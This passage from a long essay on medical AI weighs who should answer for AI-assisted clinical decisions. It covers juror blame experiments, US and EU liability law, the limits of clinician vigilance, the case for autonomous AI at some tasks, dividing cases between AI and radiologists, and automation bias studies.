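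Greater accuracy does not defeat this argument, because even a very accurate program cannot lose a licence. But Parsons and Rodman write that ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. By that standard, the junior doctor did not own her decision if she only accepted the diagnosis the system rated most likely.

Holding people accountable does not reliably make them more careful, as Mosier and colleagues found with pilots. Hospitals and developers can also answer for a bad outcome by explaining it, paying compensation and fixing the system. But they cannot easily supply the personal stake at the moment of decision that Parsons and Rodman have in mind.

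The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) advises those boards that the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should answer for any harm. A doctor who follows the AI's advice should be able to give a reason, and following it without one may breach the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the advice should document why and be ready to defend the decision. Even if the software is too complex for anyone to trace its reasoning, the doctor should offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output, which is a demanding requirement for someone using an LLM.

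The FSMB also wants closer scrutiny of the doctor as AI takes on work that resembles the practice of medicine. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) argue instead, in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, that the human's share of responsibility shrinks as a system automates more. They base responsibility on how much control the doctor has, whereas the FSMB focuses on the risk to patients. Basing responsibility on control seems fairer to the doctor, but state boards have no power over software and can discipline only the people they license.

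FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a review that began in May 2026 and includes the 2024 policy. The workgroup will draft recommendations or model guidelines, focusing particularly on AI that does clinical work with little or no direct physician supervision.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

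One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level around the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that this explanation hid the roles of the control room's designers and of managers who had put off repairing a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

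The doctor in the chest-pain case would be in much the same position if the man died, because her name is on the order. Giorgetti and colleagues describe how a clinic could create this situation without meaning to, by buying a system that outperforms doctors, having the doctors check its output, and giving each of them more patients because checking is quick. Most of the doctors would probably end up approving whatever the system suggested, while remaining liable for it.

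AMA and DiMe's *Phase 1 Landscape Report*, the groundwork for the August framework, acknowledges that physicians remain responsible for decisions that AI influences, even though they cannot always see how the system might fail. The WMA holds that final responsibility "must always lie with the physician", but it also wants legal liability to reflect each party's role in design, deployment and use. The WMA's two positions are compatible if a doctor can be accountable to the patient for a decision without being liable for all of the damages.

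### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with the AI

Blame can also change how doctors behave. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how the public assigns blame, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in June 2025. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, which led to delayed treatment and death.

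The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One had no AI. In the other four, an AI either had or had not found the abnormality, and some participants also learned its error rates. The radiologist made the same mistake in every condition, but the verdicts in the brain-bleed case varied widely.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
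| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

A radiologist who expects to face such jurors has good reason to agree when the AI flags something. If she disagrees and is wrong, she is in a much worse position than if the hospital had never bought the software. When she agrees with a false alarm, the patient bears most of the harm, through further tests and worry. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

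Parsons and Rodman expect a clinician who must answer for the result to think harder about it. But the same pressure could lead her to conclude that agreeing with the AI is safer, which would weaken their argument. Deferring would sometimes be good for patients, since an accurate AI will flag bleeds that she missed, but her own judgement would have less effect on the decision.

The experiment is a limited guide to real courts because real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Every version also involved a radiologist who had missed something, so the experiment did not test how jurors would treat a radiologist who harmed a patient by acting on a false alarm.

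How a hospital organises the work can reduce the penalty. In a follow-up experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand without the AI's result. An independent first reading therefore gives doctors some legal protection as well as their own opinion, though it takes more of their time.

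### Liability in the United States

The standard of care in US malpractice law is, roughly, the care that a competent doctor in the same specialty would have given. Physicians are accountable under that standard whether or not they used AI (AJMC, 2026). A patient's lawyer could fault a doctor for ignoring a tool that their peers use or for relying on it too heavily (Medical Economics, 2025).

The legal standard of care may be changing. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a restatement of malpractice law that relies less on customary practice and more on reasonable care. If courts follow it, a doctor who ignored an accurate AI might not be able to defend herself by showing that her colleagues ignored it too. The law professor Sara Gerke told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine the standard of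 care.

Courts have decided little about the liability of AI developers so far, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. The law firm's main example is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a case about software for preventing heart disease. Because the software licence left final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses with the clinic, the court held that the developer owed no duty of care in negligence on those matters. Hogan Lovells suggests that companies can reduce their legal risk by stating in marketing and training that AI does not replace independent medical decisions. Medical associations defend clinicians' final authority for the sake of patients, but it can also protect developers from lawsuits.

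### Liability in Europe

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, considers the same problem under English law. She cites earlier scholars who expected malpractice law to require the use of machines once they were demonstrably better at diagnosis. She argues instead that a better average record should not by itself oblige a doctor to use or follow an AI. That duty would arise only if an institution had endorsed the tool and the doctor had enough information to judge its output in context. She also argues that courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controlled, so a hospital or developer would gain nothing from opaque software.

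The European Union has no liability law specifically for AI, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. A patient who blames a doctor still depends on national law, which typically requires proof of fault. *Policy on deployment of AI in healthcare* (2024), from the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), calls for wider insurance cover for AI.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does more to change developers' position. It counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

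Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the patient the same compensation even if a third party, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm. It may still try to recover part of the money from that party under national law. A licence like HeartWise's would probably protect a developer less in the EU. The developer could argue that a program that sometimes errs is not defective if a clinician is supposed to check it. But courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, which may include a tired doctor accepting its advice. According to the directive's preamble, warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

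## The case that clinician review is too weak a safeguard

Many people who want humans to stay responsible for medical decisions also worry that a tired doctor will accept bad advice. They doubt that anyone could check one output after another well. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warned against relying on clinicians' vigilance and suggested ways to design systems that support it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the clinician in the loop a "flawed solution" that moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and Abulibdeh and colleagues think it does more to reassure people than to protect them. The law professor W. Nicholson Price, who wrote *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that individual clinicians are poorly prepared to do this checking.

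### Why careful reviewers miss errors

When an AI system rarely makes mistakes, each one is harder to catch. If one drafted reply in 200 contains a dangerous error, a doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day will encounter one about every two working weeks, after approving nearly 200 sound drafts. AHRQ calls the resulting loss of attention a "vigilance decrement".

The errors are also hard to spot, because an LLM writes false sentences as fluently as true ones and nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that writes up consultations, makes this point about omissions and changes of emphasis. To find an omission, the doctor has to check the record or remember the conversation, which is much of the work the software was meant to save.

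Clinicians rarely have time to review AI output thoroughly. Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Health Populi (2026) about a study that found a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day to provide recommended preventive care alone. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that in many poorer countries, each clinician has so many patients that such oversight is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing".

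More staff would ease the shortage of time, but reviewers also lack information. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who sees what she judges to be a benign cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to justify skipping the biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool was right. The tool may have detected something she missed, or it may have misread the image, and she cannot tell which because she cannot see how it reached its result.

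Some faults do not show up in any single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others because it had learned features of the original hospital's physical environment. A radiologist reviewing one X-ray and the algorithm's answer could not have discovered this fault, but someone comparing results across hospitals could have.

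Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar argument about inequality. If a tool underestimates risk in, say, older women from one ethnic minority, each doctor may see too few of these patients to notice, and may not even know where to look. Price notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

### The checks that others drop

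Critics also think that having a reviewer makes everyone else less careful. Their clearest example is the American exemption for decision support, under which the regulator doesn't check the software because a doctor is expected to review its output. *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (Price, 2024) points out that the doctor may just take the first item on the software's list, in which case neither the regulator nor the doctor has checked anything.

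*Clinician in the AI Loop*, by the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, calls the reviewer "a crutch for manufacturers", who can pass risk on to users instead of designing it out. Contracts can also shift risk to users. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the hospital group MedStar Health, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that vendors of electronic records typically have hold-harmless clauses, which leave liability with hospitals and doctors. He sees the same happening with AI.

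Apart from the legal exemption, this part of the case rests mostly on incentives. It would be stronger with evidence that developers test a product less thoroughly when they expect a clinician to check its output.

Price adds that people disagree about what the reviewer is for. A system designer may want the reviewer to raise overall accuracy, while a patient may want her to put his case first or protect his dignity. Doctors may want to keep the role for their job security and prestige. Unless someone settles this, a hospital can believe its doctors are checking for accuracy while the doctors think their job is to explain the results.

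### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

In the npj Digital Medicine commentary that Duke Health summarises, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four conditions a reviewer needs before her judgement can protect anyone: knowledge of how the system behaves, enough time to check its output, the authority to disagree with it and a practical way to step in. They want hospitals to build in these conditions from the day they buy a system until they retire it. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, describes the second condition as "cognitive space", which is a useful correction because a reviewer who is often interrupted can check less in the same amount of time.

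A family doctor might be approving AI-drafted replies between appointments when a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The draft says yes, with food, and recommends rest and ice. But a hospital started her on an anticoagulant last month, and ibuprofen would raise her risk of bleeding.

The doctor can catch this without understanding how an LLM works. It would help her far more to know that the software does not read letters from other hospitals, because she would then check for new medicines herself. The developer could tell her, or the clinic could find out by testing. Nobody can fully explain the model's reasoning, but a list of the records it reads would fit on half a page. Critics sometimes treat these two kinds of opacity as a single problem.

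Time is the condition she is most likely to lack. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that messages from patients rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. She can read the draft in a few seconds, but checking it against the record takes much longer. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which messages about clinical interpretation took physicians the most time each, while frequent edits about scheduling took the most time in total. Better scheduling drafts might therefore free some time for questions like the one about ibuprofen.

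A clinician who reviews AI-drafted replies can delete a draft and write her own answer, but her authority covers only that message. If she notices that the software keeps missing new medicines, she needs to be able to tell someone who can stop it from drafting replies about drugs. She could also lose some of her authority in practice if the clinic set a target for how many drafts its doctors should use.

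The clinician can intervene effectively as long as no message goes out until she presses send. She would be much less able to intervene if the software replied by itself and she read the exchange that evening, because the patient might already have taken the tablets.

So this doctor has much of the authority and ability she needs but lacks knowledge and time. Having all four might still not be enough. In an experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), participants could replay each heart sound as often as they liked and reject the AI's answer. Afterwards, only 6 of 48 said, without being asked directly, that the AI had become less reliable. The researchers had told them it was 96% accurate, so their knowledge of the system was out of date.

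There is some evidence that doctors do not approve AI drafts without scrutiny. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks. The clinicians began 42% of their 919 replies from a blank page, and when they started from the draft, they usually kept a tenth of its text or less. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that few clinicians in real clinics used the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing. But these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and doctors have to read a poor draft to repair it. They have less reason to read closely once most drafts are good enough to send. Doctors can also rewrite a draft without catching its mistakes, and Ratwani says that 75% of physicians in simulations missed an error in a draft.

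### What the critics would put in its place

As long as clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give them a clear and limited job. He told Michigan Law that explaining results kindly to a patient and double-checking them for accuracy are different tasks, and that a hospital should decide which one it expects. Some people interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* would reverse the roles, with a clinician reading the scan and the AI checking her reading for errors. She would not have to monitor a system that is nearly always right, but she would still have to judge whether the errors it flags are real.

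Other checks would happen before any doctor sees an output. A hospital can first run a new system on its own patients' records, which would probably have exposed the problem with the pneumonia algorithm. Price also proposes that the FDA require developers to test their products with minimal help from clinicians. Such a test would reveal whether a product is safe only when an attentive specialist corrects it, before a clinic without a specialist buys it.

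After launch, a central team can see patterns that no single doctor can. Suppose 300 doctors each approve 20 drafts a day and, as before, one draft in 200 contains a dangerous error. That makes about 30 dangerous drafts a day across the hospital, enough for the team to notice that many involve medicines started elsewhere. But the team would have to find those drafts first, and a random check of 200 would turn up about one. Price's proposal to spot-check random samples would therefore need large samples or a way to pick out the riskier messages.

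Duke Health already manages more than 100 algorithms centrally. Nicoleta Economou, who runs the programme and co-wrote the four conditions, says Duke is adding a flag to its safety reports so that staff can mark when an algorithm was involved. Clinicians who know about AI then help investigate. MedStar has a similar mechanism, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff often do not realise that AI contributed to a problem. MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools regularly instead.

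A monitoring team also needs the power to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) outlines a radiology team of senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers who could suspend the AI, restrict its use or require retraining. The paper warns that the team's logs may be incomplete and that aggregate figures can hide clinically important errors. Abulibdeh and colleagues would also give affected communities the power to suspend harmful systems. That could bring in people with a reason to look for harms that hospital staff overlook, but someone would have to decide who speaks for a community and how quickly it could act.

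The critics disagree about what the clinician should eventually do. Abulibdeh and colleagues want the AI to be one contributor to a clinical deliberation, which keeps people at the centre. Price's long-term aim is AI that works safely where no expert is available, because requiring an ophthalmologist to check an eye-screening tool defeats the purpose of using it in a town that has no ophthalmologist. His position is close to that of people who would let AI make some decisions alone. Wachter's 2024 article was about supporting clinicians' vigilance, but he now also asks what should happen if studies show that the human makes the results worse.

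### Whether hospitals can afford it

All this takes money and skill that many hospitals lack. Wachter told Tradeoffs (2026) that until a couple of years ago, perhaps 10 or 20 of UCSF's roughly 30,000 staff analysed its data to improve care. By comparison, the Atlanta Braves baseball team has about 20 analysts in a staff of 500. UCSF is a leading academic centre, so a small rural hospital will probably have far fewer analysts.

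Price accepts that smaller hospitals often have only their clinicians to rely on. He wants well-resourced medical centres, policymakers and non-profit organisations to develop standards that everyone can use. *Enabling collaborative governance of medical AI* proposes that central regulators support hospitals' own checks. With shared standards, hospitals would not each have to design their own test, but somebody would still have to run it on local patients. Regional centres could perhaps do this for several small hospitals.

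The objection is serious, but it does not show that review by individual clinicians is an adequate safeguard. A hospital that cannot afford an analyst is unlikely to give its doctors enough time to check every output. A hospital that can do neither has a good reason not to use the riskier tools.

Wachter also doubts that hospitals have enough incentive to pay for this work, because he thinks their accountability for delivering better care is "a little wimpy". Abulibdeh and colleagues propose making institutions liable, which would strengthen that accountability but could also deter hospitals from buying useful software. Ratwani expects adoption to suffer if the law places the whole burden on hospitals, and he would make vendors share it.

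### Whether anyone would be answerable

If the developer, the hospital and the doctor are all responsible, each can blame the others. Clinicians and other participants in the focus group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about who should be accountable. Some wanted all three to share accountability, while others thought clinicians should keep full responsibility for the care they provide.

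Sharing responsibility is dangerous if it leaves nobody with a particular duty, but each party can have a separate one. In the ibuprofen case, the developer could answer for failing to say which records the software reads, and the clinic for switching it on without testing it. The doctor could answer for sending the reply if she knew about the anticoagulant, or if she had been told to check for new medicines and had time to do so. The patient should not have to work out who did what before she gets compensation. The EU's new product liability rules would spare her that if the software was defective.

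This arrangement would be fairer than leaving the doctor as the moral crumple zone, but Parsons and Rodman also want the person who decides to have a stake in what happens to this patient, and a monitoring team will probably never meet her. Someone at the clinic would still have to call her, explain the mistake and tell her to stop taking the tablets.

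## The case for letting AI decide some matters alone

Price and other critics of clinician review mostly want better checks around the doctor. A more radical proposal is to remove the doctor from some decisions. The JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* makes the best-known case for this. Zeke Emanuel wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, and with Vinod Khosla and his son Neal.

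The Khoslas have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, has invested in Curai and was an early backer of OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing them. The oncologist Vinay Prasad thinks the complaint is selective, because most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would like someone without a conflict to write a rebuttal each time. The Khoslas' interests are a good reason to scrutinize their choice of studies, but don't make their argument wrong.

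### The argument in JAMA

The essay is about cognitive work and accepts that robots cannot yet perform surgery or deliver babies by themselves. It argues that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) give the main results behind this argument.

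| Task | Comparison | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Favourable ratings for drawing out complaints from actors playing patients (Google's AMIE) | 97% | 50% |
| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases |
| Choosing tests | Correct diagnoses in 56 difficult cases (a Microsoft system) | About four times as many, at 19.1% lower cost per case | Worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet |
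| Prescribing | Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations (AMIE) | 90% | 37% |
| Chronic disease | Median time to reach the best insulin dose in type 2 diabetes | 15 days | More than 56 days |

The essay argues that a doctor who checks an AI that outperforms them will probably make its decisions worse. Its main evidence is a review of 106 experiments in which pairing people with AI helped when the people were better at the task and hurt when the AI was better. The essay attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors may also lose skill as they rely on AI. A similar shift happened in chess, where an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone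 had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers.

In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel imagines an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who caught its one mistake in 1,000 patients but overturned two correct answers would raise the number of mistakes from one to two. But some mistakes do more harm than others. Her review would still be well worth having if she stopped the AI from giving anticoagulants to a man with a torn aorta and her own two mistakes were unnecessary blood tests.

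The authors predict that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Emanuel's later newspaper article had a more cautious title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026). Another forecast, reported by Axios, is that humans will stay in the loop on decisions for five years and that regulators will approve autonomous systems for "well-defined, lower-risk scenarios" within a decade. The two forecasts differ less than the argument around them suggests, because both are about AI taking over particular tasks rather than replacing doctors generally.

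### Four premises

The case for removing the doctor from a task depends on four premises:

1. AI is more accurate than doctors at the task, on average.
2. Doctors who correct the AI do more harm than good overall.
3. Results from tests carry over to real patients.
4. Accuracy matters more than anything else that a doctor's decision provides.

Studies could settle the first three, although someone has to decide how to weigh one kind of harm against another. The last is a judgement about values, since a trial could show how much accuracy patients give up by insisting on a human decision, but not whether they would be wrong to insist.

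There is good evidence that AI is more accurate than clinicians, at least on written cases. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard study in which two senior physicians compared diagnoses without knowing which came from an AI, and preferred the AI's. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes from recent trials that leading LLMs can match or beat clinicians on selected diagnostic and treatment problems. The JAMA paper acknowledges a few recent studies in which doctors did at least as well, including in diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features.

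They dismiss a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The models in their own evidence are out of date too, but that evidence is still relevant because a better model will probably beat doctors if an old one did. A draw between doctors and an old model is only weak evidence of how a new one would do.

Even if the AI does better on average, doctors may be better on some cases. If they are better with unusual presentations, for example, and the hospital can identify those patients in advance, it should send them to a doctor. The premise about corrections also depends on how the hospital organises review. A doctor who overrules the AI only when she has information it lacked may do much better than one who overrules it whenever she disagrees.

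### From test cases to patients

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, as the authors admit. The cardiologist Eric Topol said that the claim of superiority "remains unproven" because the studies were not based on real-world medicine. In a written case, someone has usually already selected the relevant facts.

This was Wachter's main objection at first. He agreed that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a "curated set of facts", and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients often don't know which facts matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical summary.

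Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in an essay that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They pointed out that the laypeople in the Oxford study were relaying someone else's symptoms. One layperson described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", which Emanuel and Baker-Butler think the patient would not have done. This is a fair criticism of the study, but real patients also play down or forget symptoms. The AMIE results don't settle the matter either, because the patients were actors working from a case.

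They have better evidence from 461 real online visits in which an AI questioned the patients itself. They report that the AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of the doctors, who could see its advice. Wachter now expects AI to learn to understand messy cases accurately, so on this point the two sides disagree mainly about the implications.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns that a good recommendation may still fail to make anyone healthier. He draws on the history of quality measurement. For decades, hospitals have measured processes, such as whether staff followed a guideline, in the hope that patients would do better. Some of these measures track outcomes closely, but others spread despite weak evidence. Ranji thinks AI research is repeating the mistake by scoring diagnoses and test choices. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where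 an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

The Kenyan trial tested AI that advised clinicians, not AI working alone, so Emanuel could reply that the clinicians diluted its benefit. But Ranji's demand for trials that measure patients' health, experience and safety applies whichever of them is right. The insulin trial comes closest to meeting that demand, because it involved real patients whose health depended on the dose. However, glucose readings soon show when a dose is wrong, while a missed cancer may not come to light for a year, so success with insulin is weak evidence that AI should diagnose alone.

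Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics, and says that unresolved questions about regulation, liability and payment are holding this back. Hospitals could still do some of this testing through shadow deployment, comparing the software's decisions with the doctors' before giving the software any authority. But measuring how patients fare under AI-only care would require some patients to receive it.

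### Whether accuracy matters most

John Whyte of the AMA objects to the essay, and told Axios that carrying out a diagnostic test does not amount to practising medicine. He may be right, but that doesn't mean a doctor should approve each diagnosis. A hospital could let AI make the diagnosis and have a doctor spend the time saved explaining it and helping the patient choose a treatment.

Prasad goes further and asks how much of the human side needs a specialist. He guesses that an oncologist may spend 5% of the week on long end-of-life conversations, and notes that a nurse or a palliative care doctor can have many of them. He imagines the essayists would prefer AI plus a kind local nurse who visits the patient at home.

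Wachter bases his case for doctors on what they do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he argues that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". He compares doctors to hotel doormen, who do much more than open the door, as a hotel may discover only after installing an automatic one. He expects patients to keep valuing the other work doctors do even as AI improves, but he accepts that reasonable people disagree about how much of medicine that work makes up.

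Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas keeping doctors in charge can. They put doctors' wrong diagnoses at about 12 million a year and cite studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions were prescribed drugs considered unsuitable for their age. But Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. Estimating the harm from keeping doctors in charge requires knowing both how many errors they make and how many of those AI would have avoided.

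Even with that number, people could disagree. Someone might accept a slightly higher risk of a wrong diagnosis in return for a doctor who knows her and will answer for the decision. Making that choice for every patient is harder to defend, particularly if the difference in risk is large. Emanuel also expects the public to forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. Hospitals will have to take that reaction into account, but it does not help a patient whom the machine would have saved.

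### Patients who cannot see a doctor

Many patients have no attentive doctor for AI to replace. In Tradeoffs' *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’* (2026), Wachter says that Americans without good insurance often cannot get a primary care appointment and end up in the emergency room. He expects a basic tier of mostly AI care, with human care for those who can pay. The more expensive tier might have "no greater clinical outcomes", and if the JAMA paper is right, its patients could even get worse decisions.

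For someone who would otherwise wait for care or get none, the AI only has to be better than waiting or going untreated, even if a doctor would do better. The access argument therefore sets a lower standard for the AI than the argument in JAMA does. The AI must still recognise an emergency, and the patient must be able to reach a hospital when it does.

Vinod Khosla made the economic case in Khosla Ventures' *The Opportunity for AI in Healthcare is here now!*, which predicts "near free expertise" and a trillion-dollar business opportunity. In one example he gives, an AI-based primary care visit cost roughly a fifth as much as a telehealth visit and a tenth as much as a clinic visit. But that price included human oversight, so a large saving may be possible without letting the AI decide alone. At the time, Khosla wanted doctors to supervise an AI fully, like a new intern, for five to seven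 years after it met the required standard, and then have it work under a doctor's licence for another decade. That timetable runs well past 2030, so he seems to have become more confident since.

Patients may not pay less when care becomes cheaper to provide. Wachter points out that a hospital whose doctors save a few minutes on notes might add another patient to their schedules. According to the forecast in Axios, costs will likewise fall only once payment depends on outcomes.

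The argument has reached American politics. In autumn 2026, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). The same week, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Patients and doctors can ignore a second opinion, so Kennedy's claim supports wider access to AI more than it supports letting AI decide alone.

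### Dividing the work

A hospital could divide cases between AI and doctors instead of giving either one the whole task. This idea draws heavily on an experiment with professional radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Showing the radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence, even though both drew on the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, it is usually best to give each case either to a human alone or to the AI alone.

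This is in some tension with the JAMA essay, which makes radiology its one exception, the field where humans and AI work best together. The essay's reason is that AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists. That supports keeping radiologists, but not necessarily showing them the AI's answer.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the experiment, developed the idea with Topol in a July 2025 editorial in the journal Radiology. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. He and Topol argue that, on current evidence, neither full automation nor having a radiologist and an AI work together on everything is best. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) sets out their three alternatives. The AI can go first, for instance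 by preparing the patient's history for the radiologist. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to write up the report. Or the hospital can allocate cases, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others and both working on the rest.

Having the AI prepare the history could repeat the problem in the chest-pain case, where a summary left out an old scan. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol say AI must get substantially better at handling this kind of context before hospitals adopt the arrangement widely. They prefer dividing cases between AI and clinicians. An AI might clear normal scans by itself and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist, or the hospital might sort cases by risk or complexity.

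Allocation avoids the harm described in the JAMA paper, because nobody overrules the AI on the scans it clears. It also spares radiologists from searching hundreds of normal images for a rare mistake. But some scans then skip the radiologist by design, and patients depend on the rule that decides which ones. If an AI clears 400 of 1,000 chest X-rays and three of the 400 show an early tumour, no radiologist will see those three. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many of the three a hurried radiologist would have found, and on what she finds in the other 600 now that she has more time for each. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy and what happens to patients afterwards, and to publish the results.

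## Whether clinicians notice when the AI is wrong

Even if a hospital lets AI handle some cases alone, its doctors still have to check the rest, and patients depend on them to notice mistakes. Researchers usually measure how often clinicians do this with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in test cases. In most experiments clinicians missed many of these errors, although some of the most quoted figures probably exaggerate the harm the AI did.

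### Early experiments with images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. Each was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

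| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than their seniors to accept a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which could send a healthy woman for further tests.

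The gap between the columns probably overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt the radiologists' accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising the scores in the first column. Sánchez adds that a system in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers.

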